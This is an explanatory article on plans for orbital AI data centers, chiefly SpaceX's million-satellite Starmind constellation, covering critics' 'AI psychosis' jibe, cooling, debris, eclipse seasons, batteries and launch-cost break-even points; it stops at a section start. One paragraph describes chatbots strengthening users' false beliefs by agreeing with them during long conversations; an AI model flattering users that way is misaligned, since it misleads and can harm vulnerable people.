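# The "AI psychosis" criticism of orbital data centers

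## The plan to run AI in orbit

In early July 2026, engineers and other experts attacked plans, promoted above all by Elon Musk, to run artificial intelligence on satellites. They cited the difficulty of cooling the chips, the danger of debris and the mass that rockets would have to lift. Some insultingly called the enthusiasm for these plans "AI-induced psychosis", after the informal name for delusions that develop in some heavy chatbot users.

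An orbital data center is one or more satellites that run computing work, such as AI models, on board and draw power from their own solar panels. Nobody has yet built one near the scale Musk proposes.

### Why AI companies are short of power

A data center on the ground is a building or campus full of computers that people use over a network. The computers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person. In an AI data center, most of the electricity goes to GPUs, chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 model draws around 140 kW, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. That is the average consumption of more than a hundred American homes. Practically all of that power turns into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the chips produce it.

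The chips are used for training and inference. Training builds an AI model and requires thousands of linked chips to run one job for weeks, constantly exchanging intermediate results. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and each request needs only a few chips, often in a single rack. Satellites exchange data much more slowly than racks in one hall, so the research group Forethought, in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), expects orbital data centers to do only inference, at least early on.

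AI companies now plan their sites in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Forethought cites projections that demand for data centers may more than double by 2030, but a new site can wait several years for a grid connection. The grid operator has to check that existing lines and power stations can carry the load, and often has to build more. Developers have responded by bringing their own generators. Musk's AI company xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation at its site in Memphis, and OpenAI and Oracle have placed large turbine orders for new campuses in Texas. But gas turbine makers now have order backlogs of several years too.

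The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026), lists local resistance to noise among the obstacles to building data centers on Earth, along with shortages of land, electricity and fresh water for cooling. Musk also cites the effect on communities in his case for orbital data centers. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, he argues that AI's demand for electricity cannot be met on Earth "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment."

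Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has warned that the industry is "running out of electricity" (Goldman, 2026, *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*). Forethought is less worried, and probably right. Turbine makers can expand their factories, and a company that cannot get a grid connection can, at a premium, run a site on its own mix of gas, solar panels and batteries. On this view, the shortage makes building slower and more expensive but does not prevent it. The case for orbit therefore depends on whether a company that must leave the grid anyway can build sooner and more cheaply in space than in Texas.

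### What an orbital data center consists of

The chips can be much the same as on the ground. Nearly everything around them changes.

Solar panels replace the grid connection. Above the atmosphere they receive full-strength sunlight, with no clouds and, in a well-chosen orbit, hardly any night. Batteries supply power when the data center passes through the Earth's shadow. They also smooth out jumps in demand when the chips start a heavy calculation, a need that Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineer at Northeastern University, raised with Goldman.

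In orbit, radiators replace the fans, chillers and cooling towers. A ground data center releases its heat into air or water, but a satellite is in a vacuum, where the only lasting way to shed heat is to emit it as infrared light. A liquid therefore has to carry the heat from the chips to large panels that radiate it away.

SpaceX intends to send data between the computing satellites by laser, where a data center on the ground would use fiber-optic cable. Lasers would also link them to Starlink, the constellation of more than 10,000 satellites that SpaceX already uses to sell internet access, and Starlink would pass the traffic down to ground stations. Radio is only a backup, mainly for commands and for reports on the satellites' condition. But the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to rule on the plan because it licenses the radio use of American satellites.

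Data centers on the ground have no equivalent to a satellite's thrusters. In the technical attachment to its license application, SpaceX says the thrusters raise the satellite from where the rocket releases it to its working altitude, hold it there, steer it away from other objects, and remove it at the end of its life. They can remove it by sending it into the atmosphere, where it burns up, or by moving it to a disposal orbit around the Earth or the Sun.

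### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

The data centers would operate in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most satellites fly. A satellite at 600 km moves at about 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in 97 minutes. In an ordinary orbit at that height, it can spend more than a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, which is a problem for a solar-powered data center meant to run continuously.

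The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. It passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always off to one side of the satellite and the Earth rarely comes between them. An orbit would not normally stay lined up like this, because the direction of the Sun changes as the Earth travels around it. But the extra pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At a tilt of roughly 97 to 99 degrees from the equator (90 would pass exactly over the poles), the plane turns by just under one degree a day, which keeps pace with the Sun. Engineers call any orbit with this property, including the dawn-dusk orbit, sun-synchronous. For part of the year, satellites in lower dawn-dusk orbits still pass through the Earth's shadow.

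Solar panels are much more productive in orbit than on the ground, though estimates of the gain differ. Google has said that a panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as on Earth, while Forethought estimates an advantage of three to five times over a good site on the ground.

### SpaceX's million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch and operate up to one million satellites as an "Orbital Data Center system". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) summarized the request a few days later. The satellites would fly 500 to 2,000 km up, in shells (layers of similar altitude) no more than 50 km thick. Some would be in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level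 civilization", a hypothetical society that uses the entire energy output of its star.

*SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cites a European Space Agency count of 16,910 satellites in orbit when SpaceX applied. SpaceX requested 59 times as many. The million is best read as the most that SpaceX wanted room for, because it is an upper limit and SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the rules that require an operator to launch its satellites by set dates and to post a bond in case it does not.

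Three days after the application, SpaceX took over xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The stated aim was to deploy data centers in space, as AFP reported in *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026). The merger put the rockets, the satellites and a large customer for computing in one company.

SpaceX gave a more exact picture of the constellation in March, when it answered objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and others. The answer, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), includes a "representative" layout of 998,240 satellites in four groups:

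| Altitude | Orbit | Arrangement | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | about 30° to the equator | 750 rings of 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | sun-synchronous | 22 rings of 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | about 30° to the equator | 750 rings of 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | sun-synchronous | 22 rings of 11,539 | 253,858 |

In the sun-synchronous rings, the satellites would be spaced about 4 km apart all the way around the planet. The FCC authorized the constellation in November 2026 for altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

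### One satellite, and a million of them

In June 2026, days before SpaceX was due to price its shares for its stock-market debut, Musk presented the first public design for a single satellite, called AI1, in a 30-minute video. Later that month the constellation was named Starmind, as Wall reported in *Another 'Star' is born* (2026).

According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, an AI1 satellite is 20 m tall and 70 m from tip to tip when unfolded, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8. It delivers 120 kW to its chips on average and 150 kW at peak. Musk compared this to one GB300 rack, so each satellite is roughly equivalent to one rack in a ground data center, with its own power supply and cooling. SpaceX says the satellite will accept computing modules from any supplier, and it plans to make its own chips in a factory it is building with Tesla.

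The solar array is rated at 150 kW and yields 250 watts per square meter, according to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*. That implies 600 square meters of panel, more than the area of two tennis courts. The chips alone would draw the full 150 kW at peak, so the satellite would presumably need its batteries at those times to power its pumps, lasers and thrusters as well. A pumped-liquid radiator of up to 110 square meters would remove the heat. Tom's Hardware gives the operating altitude as roughly 600 km.

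SpaceX has not published the mass of an AI1, only a ratio of 70 kW per ton, and it does not say whether this refers to average or peak power. Assuming metric tons, an AI1 weighs about 2.1 tonnes if the ratio refers to peak power and about 1.7 tonnes if it refers to average power. Either way, that is two to three times the weight of the Starlink model that makes up most of the present fleet. The ratio is equivalent to a mass per kilowatt of 14 kg, which is how much a rocket must lift for each kilowatt of computing power. If the ratio refers to peak power, the figure is 18 kg for each kilowatt continuously available to the chips.

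These numbers may already be out of date. In July, Musk raised the design's power to about 160 kW on average and 250 kW at peak, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a page on a retailer's blog. SpaceX's page still had the June figures in August, and the published estimates of the whole constellation are based on them.

The best known of these estimates is 120 GW, or a million satellites at 120 kW each, from Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Ars Technica estimated that this would power tens of millions of top-end GPUs, perhaps as many as 100 million. A GB300 rack holds 72 of them, so a million racks would hold 72 million. Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of data center construction on the ground by 2030. A complete Starmind would therefore have more capacity than everything the rest of the industry is expected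 to build in the next few years.

This total is somewhat high, though. Half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout orbit at 30 degrees to the equator, where they pass through the Earth's shadow for up to 35 minutes of every roughly 100-minute orbit. AI1's solar array could not sustain 120 kW there. If that half of the fleet lost a third of its output, the constellation would deliver about 100 GW. SpaceX could make up the difference with bigger panels and batteries, and it has told the FCC that it will design different versions for different orbital shells, but the published AI1 design is for sun-synchronous orbit.

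Multiplied by a million, the panel area comes to 600 square kilometers, about the area of Chicago. To show how daunting the idea is, Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told Goldman that one gigawatt in space would need roughly one square kilometer of panels. At SpaceX's own figure of 250 watts per square meter, it would need four square kilometers.

The satellites together would weigh around two million tons. *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, an article on the German technology site Heise, repeats Musk's estimate that all the world's rockets put about 3,000 tons into space in 2025. At that rate, launching the satellites would take six or seven centuries. Musk plans to use Starship, SpaceX's very large rocket, which is designed so that both stages can be reused. A later version is supposed to carry 200 tons, and Musk speaks of one launch an hour. A year of such flights would lift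 about 1.75 million tons, or most of the constellation, and Musk has talked of adding 100 GW of computing power annually. The proposal depends on a launch rate of that order. The satellites would also need regular replacement. Forethought assumes they would work for five years, in line with Starlink's, so SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million in service.

### Other entrants

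SpaceX has the largest plan, but other companies are also pursuing the idea. Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly its own AI chips in the dawn-dusk orbit, in November 2025 and intends to launch two test satellites as early as 2027, according to a CNN article, *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). Starcloud, a start-up based in Washington state, launched a test satellite with an AI server in November 2025 and has since applied to the FCC for a constellation of up to 88,000 satellites. Blue Origin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has announced a network of about 5,400 satellites to carry traffic for data centers and other large customers, and Bezos has said that orbital data centers could be the next step.

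China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in operation and has run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, on board. In January 2026, China announced a constellation of about 200,000 satellites that would also process data in orbit.

Suppliers have begun to follow, and in March 2026 Nvidia presented the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a version of its hardware for use in space. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 to put data centers in orbit, but by the following year he was calling the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous".

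## What the critics said in July 2026

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that SpaceX had relied on the idea of orbital data centers to sell them. Within three weeks, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a long article attacking the idea. *The Orbital Data Center Hype Machine Is Already in Orbit* (2026), an entry on the news aggregator AInauten News, gives the article's title and dates it July 1. *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, summarizes its main arguments.

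IEEE Spectrum was responding to Musk's forecast at Davos in January that space would be the lowest-cost place to put AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest" (Fortune, 2026). It considered orbital data centers still far from practical, both technically and economically, and most of its argument concerned scale. It estimated that building a million satellites would take 25 years even at ten times Starlink's present production rate, and that a 100 MW data center could need 2,500 large radiators. It also listed radiation, maintenance, debris, interference with astronomy and latency (the delay before data arrives) among the major unsolved problems.

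Futurism, an online magazine about science and technology, ran the harshest headline. It attributed to "experts" the opinion that "Anybody Who Thinks Orbital Data Centers are a Good Idea" was suffering from AI psychosis.

By July 3, Developpez.com, a French site for programmers, had quoted the phrase in the headline *Vanter les centres de données orbitaux relève d'une psychose induite par l'IA* (roughly, "touting orbital data centers is a case of AI-induced psychosis"). The rest of the headline called Musk's idea catastrophic and more a marketing argument for raising money than a revolution. In the summary, unnamed experts dismissed the plan as unrealistic and its technical problems as insurmountable.

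### Who said "AI-induced psychosis"

Neither headline contains a speaker's name, and Futurism's refers to experts. The quotation marks in the French headline suggest one person's words, but the two headlines are so close that the marks could equally enclose a loose translation of Futurism's. The phrase is best attributed to the two outlets, since the headlines don't support citing it as the verdict of a particular engineer or of engineers in general.

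The only identifiable critic is Dina Genkina, an editor at IEEE Spectrum. Genkina does not mention psychosis in the remarks Slashdot quotes. Genkina thought the motive was money and called Musk's part in the plan "honestly genius" because one of his companies would pay another to launch the hardware.

Both outlets that printed the insult later used milder language. Later in July, Developpez published *Est-ce vraiment si difficile de construire des centres de données orbitaux ?* ("Is it really so difficult to build orbital data centers?"), under nearly the same title as Ars Technica's article of that month. Developpez now described the plan's feasibility as hotly debated and the engineering challenges as considerable, having earlier called them insurmountable. In November, Tangermann (2026), in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space*, linked to Futurism's July article with the words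 "glaring questions surrounding the concept's viability".

### What the insult adds

"AI psychosis" usually refers to delusions that build up over long conversations with a chatbot, which may strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it. The term is not a medical diagnosis. Futurism itself had used it in this sense on June 23, when Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* about "AI-fueled delusional spirals" and the chatbot design features that may reinforce them.

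The technology industry had worried about such cases for at least a year. Wilkins (2025), in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, described the alarm after a prominent investor in OpenAI appeared to have a breakdown brought on by ChatGPT. Aaron Levie, a co-founder of the cloud company Box, used the term more loosely when he wrote on X that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the detailed work. In his view, they see AI succeed at a demonstration and overlook the ten or twenty further steps that a lasting result requires.

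The July headlines make most sense in Levie's meaning. Taken literally, "AI-induced" would mean that chatbots had talked the promoters into their plans, and neither headline includes any evidence of that. The literal meaning also fits some of the promoters badly. Fortune reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, has described the company's own data centers in space as a "moonshot", a word for projects that may well fail.

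In either meaning, the insult is about why people believe in orbital data centers, which has no bearing on whether they are right. Whether the radiators are large enough doesn't depend on whether a chatbot persuaded Musk of the scheme or a careful engineer drew it up. Philosophers call judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy.

The insult is also hard to reconcile with the other explanation, that the story was invented to raise money, because a deluded person sincerely believes what he says and someone inventing a story need not. The French headline makes both accusations. They could be true of different people, or of a promoter who came to believe his own pitch, but each weakens the other as an account of Musk.

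Outsiders can check most of the claims about orbital data centers themselves, so a promoter's state of mind matters less than it would if they had to take his word for everything. Anyone can calculate, for example, how much heat a panel of a given size and temperature will emit. But two of the most important numbers, the AI1 satellite's mass per kilowatt and the eventual cost of a Starship launch, come from SpaceX, and nobody outside the company can check them until the hardware flies regularly. It is fair to ask how far to trust SpaceX on those numbers, and its record of past forecasts is much better evidence than a guess about its founder's mental health.

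At the end of August, Musk mocked his critics in return, according to Benzinga's *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics* (2026). He was responding to people who claim to be "super smart" and call orbital AI impossible because of cooling. He complained that they did not know how much heat a radiator rejects per square meter, how hot the coolant is or how hot a GPU can run. Those three numbers largely determine how big the radiator has to be, but even if the critics don't know them, that does not show the plan would work.

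### Impossible, uneconomic or harmful

Apart from the "AI psychosis" insult, the July articles contain fairly ordinary engineering and environmental objections. Some critics say the plan is physically impossible, others that it could work but would cost too much, and others that it would do unacceptable damage even if it worked and made money.

| Objection | What the critics claimed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
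| Cooling | Getting rid of the chips' heat in a vacuum is extremely hard and takes enormous radiators. | Impossible or uneconomic |
| Debris hitting the satellites | Operators cannot protect the hardware from the fragments already in orbit. | Impossible or uneconomic |
| Launch mass | The hardware would weigh far more than rockets have ever had the capacity to lift. | Uneconomic |
| Factories | Satellite makers would need decades to build a million satellites. | Uneconomic |
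| Radiation | Ionizing particles, which can disrupt or damage chips, put the electronics at risk. | Uneconomic |
| Repair | Maintaining computers in orbit is an unsolved problem. | Uneconomic |
| Latency | Data takes too long to travel. | Uneconomic |
| Debris from the satellites | So many new objects would add to the danger of collisions. | Harmful |
| Astronomy | The satellites would interfere with observations of the sky. | Harmful |

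Debris appears twice because it is part of two separate objections. Developpez was concerned with protecting the data centers from debris, which is the operator's problem to manage with shielding, steering and spare satellites. The other objection is that the data centers endanger everyone else's satellites, and better shielding would do little to address it.

Some critics claimed that orbital data centers were impossible, as the French article did with the word "insurmountable", but few supported the claim with an argument. Big Think, a science and ideas magazine, made a more careful case. It described five obstacles and considered two of them to be limits set by physics and probable dealbreakers. Repair was not one of those two. A fault that software cannot fix means launching a replacement satellite, but Big Think called this "just an economics argument", which enough satellites and frequent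 launches might overcome.

The unqualified claim that nobody can cool a data center in space is wrong. The International Space Station has shed heat through radiators for years. Its main system gets rid of 70 kW (World Economic Forum, 2026), which is more than half of the average computing power of one AI1. Starcloud has also run an Nvidia chip in orbit, although Genkina noted that "their radiator was too weak to let the chip run at full power." A bigger radiator would presumably have solved that problem.

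The remaining cooling objection is about size and weight. The World Economic Forum estimated that radiators like the space station's would weigh about ten times as much as the computers they cooled, which would add to launch costs. IBM similarly noted that in many current designs the cooling system is at least as large as the computing hardware. These problems are serious, but they don't make orbital data centers physically impossible, and lighter radiators or cheaper rockets would reduce them.

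The difficulty of cooling also depends on the size of each structure. Brookings wrote of doubts about "large-sized data centers", and IEEE Spectrum used a 100 MW facility as its example. SpaceX's proposal would spread 100 MW over about 830 satellites, each with its own radiator. The total radiator area would still be very large, but no single satellite would have to pump heat across a structure hundreds of meters wide.

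Most of the list is therefore economic. António Vale, of the European Parliament's research service, had already written in April that the main barrier is "economic, rather than technical", and that much will depend on future launch costs (*What if AI data centres were put in space?*, Vale 2026). Latency is an economic problem too, because a chip with a slow link still works but can do fewer kinds of jobs, so fewer customers would pay for it.

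An economic objection that holds in 2026 may no longer hold in 2035. For example, IEEE Spectrum's estimate that building the satellites would take 25 years assumes a tenfold increase in production. A hundredfold increase would cut the time to two and a half years. Nobody has shown that SpaceX can manage that, but the estimate only measures how much production would have to grow and doesn't by itself show that such growth is impossible.

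The objections about harm apply even if the plan succeeds, and they become more serious the more it does. Engadget's *Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth* had made this argument in February. The experts it cited did not consider Musk's plan a complete fantasy, but some believed that a million satellites would have devastating effects on the environment and on the long-term usability of low Earth orbit.

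Astronomers objected that satellites in the dawn-dusk orbit would be visible mainly at dawn and dusk. Some observers need twilight to search for asteroids that come near the Earth, Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina, told Scientific American. Lawler was also worried about debris and about pollution from satellites that burn up in the atmosphere. IEEE Spectrum and Developpez did not include pollution in their July lists, but Tangermann's *Data Centers in Space Are Even More Cursed Than Previously Believed* had already raised it in Futurism in February.

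Critics often present the economic and environmental objections together, but the two partly conflict. If orbital data centers never make money, SpaceX will not launch a million of them, and the worst damage to the sky and the atmosphere will not happen. A regulator who takes that harm seriously therefore has to assume that the plan might succeed commercially. A failure on a smaller scale could still be harmful, since a few thousand abandoned satellites would be enough to worry other operators. Futurism's phrase "a good idea" covers all of these questions, but someone can reasonably think that the satellites would work and make money and still think that nobody should launch them.

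### Experts who called it workable but slow

Other specialists had taken a middle position before the July articles, expecting orbital data centers to work, but mostly later than Musk did.

In January, analysts at Deutsche Bank wrote that the difficulties with orbital data centers "seem to be engineering constraints as opposed to physics", according to *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit*. They did not expect the cost to approach that of data centers on the ground until well into the 2030s. The article also quoted a supporter, David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who called looking to space "a necessity". But his reason was the shortage of power, which does not show how soon anyone could build orbital data centers at a reasonable price.

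Rebekah Reed, a Harvard researcher who used to work at NASA, was more pessimistic. She told Tangermann in February that orbital data centers were "many years, perhaps decades, away." When the trade magazine Via Satellite (2026) asked industry leaders for its June/July issue, including companies that already had hardware in orbit, they disagreed. Their opinions depended on which problem they wanted space to solve.

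Forethought's view was the closest to Musk's. Its study, published in May, found that cooling is an easier problem than people commonly assume. Forethought also thought it plausible that Starship would reach the necessary cost and launch rate in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. That is still later than Musk's forecast, which ends in January 2029. To make orbit the cheapest place to run AI, SpaceX would also need the factories, chips and customers.

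Much of this is compatible with the economic objections from July. Deutsche Bank's analysts and IEEE Spectrum could agree on every cost for 2026 and disagree only about how fast those costs will fall. A ten-year delay would hurt SpaceX more than Google, which can treat the idea as a long-term experiment. Two weeks after the IEEE Spectrum article, Ars Technica wrote that SpaceX had "pinned the bulk of its future value on orbital data centers".

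## Solar power in orbit

The one clear physical advantage of an orbital data center is that its solar panels get far more sunlight than panels on the ground. Scientific American described orbital data centers as mostly an idea so far, but called the physics of near-constant sunlight "real". The dispute is over how much the extra energy is worth when a rocket has to lift the panels.

### Three to five times the energy

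Sunlight in Earth orbit carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. The air absorbs and scatters some of it, and manufacturers rate ground panels under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, roughly what arrives at midday under a clear sky. Sunlight in orbit is only about a third stronger than that.

Night, clouds and a low Sun matter much more. Forethought assumes that panels at a good site on the ground average 28 to 32 percent of their rated output over a year, while panels in a dawn-dusk orbit average 95 percent. With both effects combined, a square meter of panel gets the equivalent of 280 to 320 watts around the clock on the ground and about 1,290 watts in orbit. That is 4.0 to 4.6 times as much in orbit, within Forethought's range of three to five.

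Google's figure of up to eight times comes from the Project Suncatcher paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a panel in orbit with one on the ground at mid-latitude, where winters are darker. A company choosing a site for a solar-powered data center would look at Texas or a desert, so the lower range is fairer.

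### The eclipse season

Satellites in lower dawn-dusk orbits still spend some time in darkness because the Earth's axis is tilted. The Sun moves 23 degrees north and south of the equator over the year, but the plane of the orbit keeps facing the Sun's average direction. Around one of the solstices, sunlight therefore reaches the plane at a slant, and the part of the orbit near one pole passes through the Earth's shadow.

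Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculated how long this lasts for the orbits that companies have proposed:

| Orbit | Hours in shadow per year | Days with eclipses | Longest eclipse | Time in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk, 500 km | 474 | 102 | 22.7 min | 94.6% |
| Dawn-dusk, 600 km | 379 | 92 | 20.7 min | 95.7% |
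| Dawn-dusk, 1,000 km | 130 | 55 | 13.0 min | 98.5% |
| Dawn-dusk, 1,400 km | 0 | 0 | none | 100% |
| 30° to the equator, 500 km | 3,160 | 365 | 35.8 min | 64% |

The model agrees well with data from satellites already in such orbits. The European Space Agency's PROBA-2, a solar observatory at 725 km, has eclipses of up to 18 minutes for about 80 days each winter, and the model gives 18.3 minutes and 80 days.

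Higher orbits avoid Earth's shadow more easily. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places its design at about 1,600 km so that it would need no energy storage. SpaceX cannot go that high because its FCC authorization stops at 1,002 km. It had told the FCC that its high sun-synchronous orbits would be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, but Cooper and Nikas find that this requires an altitude of about 1,110 km. The difference is small, and radiation gives operators a good reason to stay lower.

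### Two studies of the whole system

Two studies from May 2026 estimate the hardware and costs involved in using this sunlight. Forethought's study estimates the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing power in six scenarios. Three are on the ground, powered by a grid connection, solar panels with gas backup, or solar panels with batteries alone. The other three are in orbit, at launch costs of $250, $100 and $50 per kilogram. Forethought assumes the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every scenario, so the totals differ only in other costs. It worked out the weight and output of its standard solar array from the specifications of Starlink's V3 satellite.

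The other study is an engineering model by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) starts from the power that reaches the chips and calculates the panels, batteries, radiators and communication links they would need. It then adds up the weights to find the most that launch and construction can cost if orbit is to compete with the ground. Turyshev uses 1 MW as a convenient unit and expects real systems to be clusters of smaller satellites. Any design has to meet the model's conditions, but a design that meets them all could still lose money.

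Both are desk studies, and neither group has tested hardware at this scale. They are useful together because Forethought is more detailed on prices and Turyshev on physical losses.

### How much panel a megawatt needs

A very simple estimate appears in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), where 5 GW takes 15 square kilometers of panels that convert 25 percent of the sunlight. That is 3,000 square meters per megawatt, with nothing lost on the way to the chips and no wear. Turyshev's base case adds the losses one at a time:

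| What the panels must cover | Adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | | 1.00 MW |
| Pumps, communications, steering and other equipment | × 1.25 | 1.25 MW |
| Losses between the panels and the satellite's power supply | ÷ 0.92 | 1.36 MW |
| Recharging batteries, with 5% of the time in shadow | × 1.058 | 1.44 MW |
| Aging, which takes 15% of the output by the end of life | ÷ 0.85 | 1.69 MW |

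Turyshev assumes that new panels produce 300 watts per square meter, so 1.69 MW requires 5,640 square meters of panels, about four-fifths of a soccer field and almost twice the simple estimate. About a third of the extra area compensates for aging, so a new satellite would produce more power than it needs.

Forethought is more pessimistic about panels. A Starlink V3 array produces about 196 watts per square meter, and Forethought expects it to lose 8 percent of its output a year, or a third over five years. Supplying Turyshev's 1.25 MW with such panels would take about 10,000 square meters. They are used because they are much cheaper. Forethought puts ordinary silicon cells at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, compared with $50 to $100 for the durable cells of traditional spacecraft. There is little reason to pay for cells that last 15 years if the chips they power will be obsolete in five.

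SpaceX's AI1 has about 600 square meters of solar panels for an average of 120 kW of computing power, or 5,000 square meters per megawatt. That leaves a fairly small margin for panel aging. If the array's 150 kW rating is for new panels, Turyshev's estimate of aging would leave 127 kW, barely more than the chips alone use. Forethought's estimate would leave only 99 kW after five years. The rating may already allow for aging, and some of the chips will have failed by then and stopped drawing power. Otherwise, AI1 would have to compute more slowly as it ages.

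### What batteries add

A satellite needs batteries to keep its chips running in shadow, plus extra panels to recharge them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a follow-up paper from August, calculates the battery weight needed for a 35-minute eclipse. The satellite equipment and chips together draw 1.25 megawatts, so they use 0.73 megawatt-hours during the eclipse. Batteries wear out quickly if they are fully drained each time, and they lose capacity with age. To allow for both, Turyshev assumes only 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram, or 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes of batteries for each megawatt of computing power.

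Half of SpaceX's constellation would orbit at 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites spend about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. Their batteries would drain and refill more than 25,000 times in five years. They would also need bigger panels to collect a full orbit's energy in the remaining two-thirds of the time. Turyshev's formula puts the increase at 5,640 to about 8,300 square meters per megawatt. But Cooper and Nikas note that these orbits are cheaper to reach and have a shorter delay to users.

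Turyshev's May base case includes no battery weight because it assumes that a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km has practically no eclipses. That assumption is too generous for chips that have to run continuously, since Cooper and Nikas give an eclipse time of 20.7 minutes. At the same watt-hours per kilogram, those eclipses would require 2.9 to 5.7 tonnes of batteries per megawatt. For a satellite with AI1's average power, that is roughly 350 to 700 kg, a large share of a craft that seems to weigh about two tonnes. The panels would also have to be larger. A 5 percent allowance for shadow is about right for the year as a whole, but on the worst days the satellite is dark for a fifth of every orbit, and recharging the batteries each time would take about 6,900 square meters of panels per megawatt.

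Turning the chips down in shadow may be cheaper than carrying the equipment to keep them running. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km that did this would lose about 4 percent of its computing time over the year, and other satellites could take over its requests. The losses would fall in one season, and in the worst weeks about a fifth of the satellites in a ring would be in shadow at once. But that season comes around December for satellites that cross the equator northward at dawn and around June for those that do so at dusk, so an operator with both kinds could spread the shortfall. Eclipses are therefore a minor problem in a dawn-dusk orbit, though they add major costs in SpaceX's other orbits.

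### When launching the panels pays off

Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than off-grid solar power on the ground once launch costs fall to about $250 per kilogram. Launches cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram today.

In Forethought's model, enough Starlink-type panels to supply one kilowatt continuously for five years weigh 17.56 kg and cost $1,198 to make. On the ground, a continuous kilowatt from solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather costs $5,590. The two options cost the same if launching the panels costs $4,392, or $250 per kilogram.

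The result depends heavily on the gas turbine. Without it, the ground site needs enough batteries to get through several cloudy days, and the cost rises to $20,307 per kilowatt, including $14,000 for batteries. Orbit then breaks even at about $1,090 per kilogram. If batteries fell to $50 per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the price Forethought assumes, the break-even point would be $519 per kilogram. The order backlogs for gas turbines therefore considerably strengthen the case for orbit while they last.

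Forethought also has a stricter threshold of about $50 per kilogram, at which solar power in orbit would have a lower levelized cost than even the cheapest power sources on the ground. Levelized cost is the total cost of building and running a power source divided by all the energy it produces. At $50 per kilogram, it would be $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour in orbit. This comparison is somewhat unfair to orbit because it leaves out the batteries and backup that a solar or wind farm on the ground needs to run a data center at night or in calm weather.

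The $250 figure, on the other hand, is somewhat too favorable to orbit because it covers only the panels. A satellite that kept running during eclipses would also need batteries. For a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit, adding their weight lowers the break-even point to between $200 and $220 per kilogram, even if the batteries are free.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google reached a similar figure by a different method. They took the weight of whole Starlink satellites and spread the launch cost over the satellites' working lives. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of solar power, while US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt on electricity. For heavier satellite designs, launch would cost as much as $7,500 a year per kilowatt. These figures leave out the price of the satellite, so by this method a company with cheap electricity would break even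 only at a launch price below $200 per kilogram.

### How much of the bill is electricity

Critics reply that cheap energy is not worth much to an AI company. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Musk on the interview show Cheeky Pint that energy is only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data center, and that most of the rest is GPUs.

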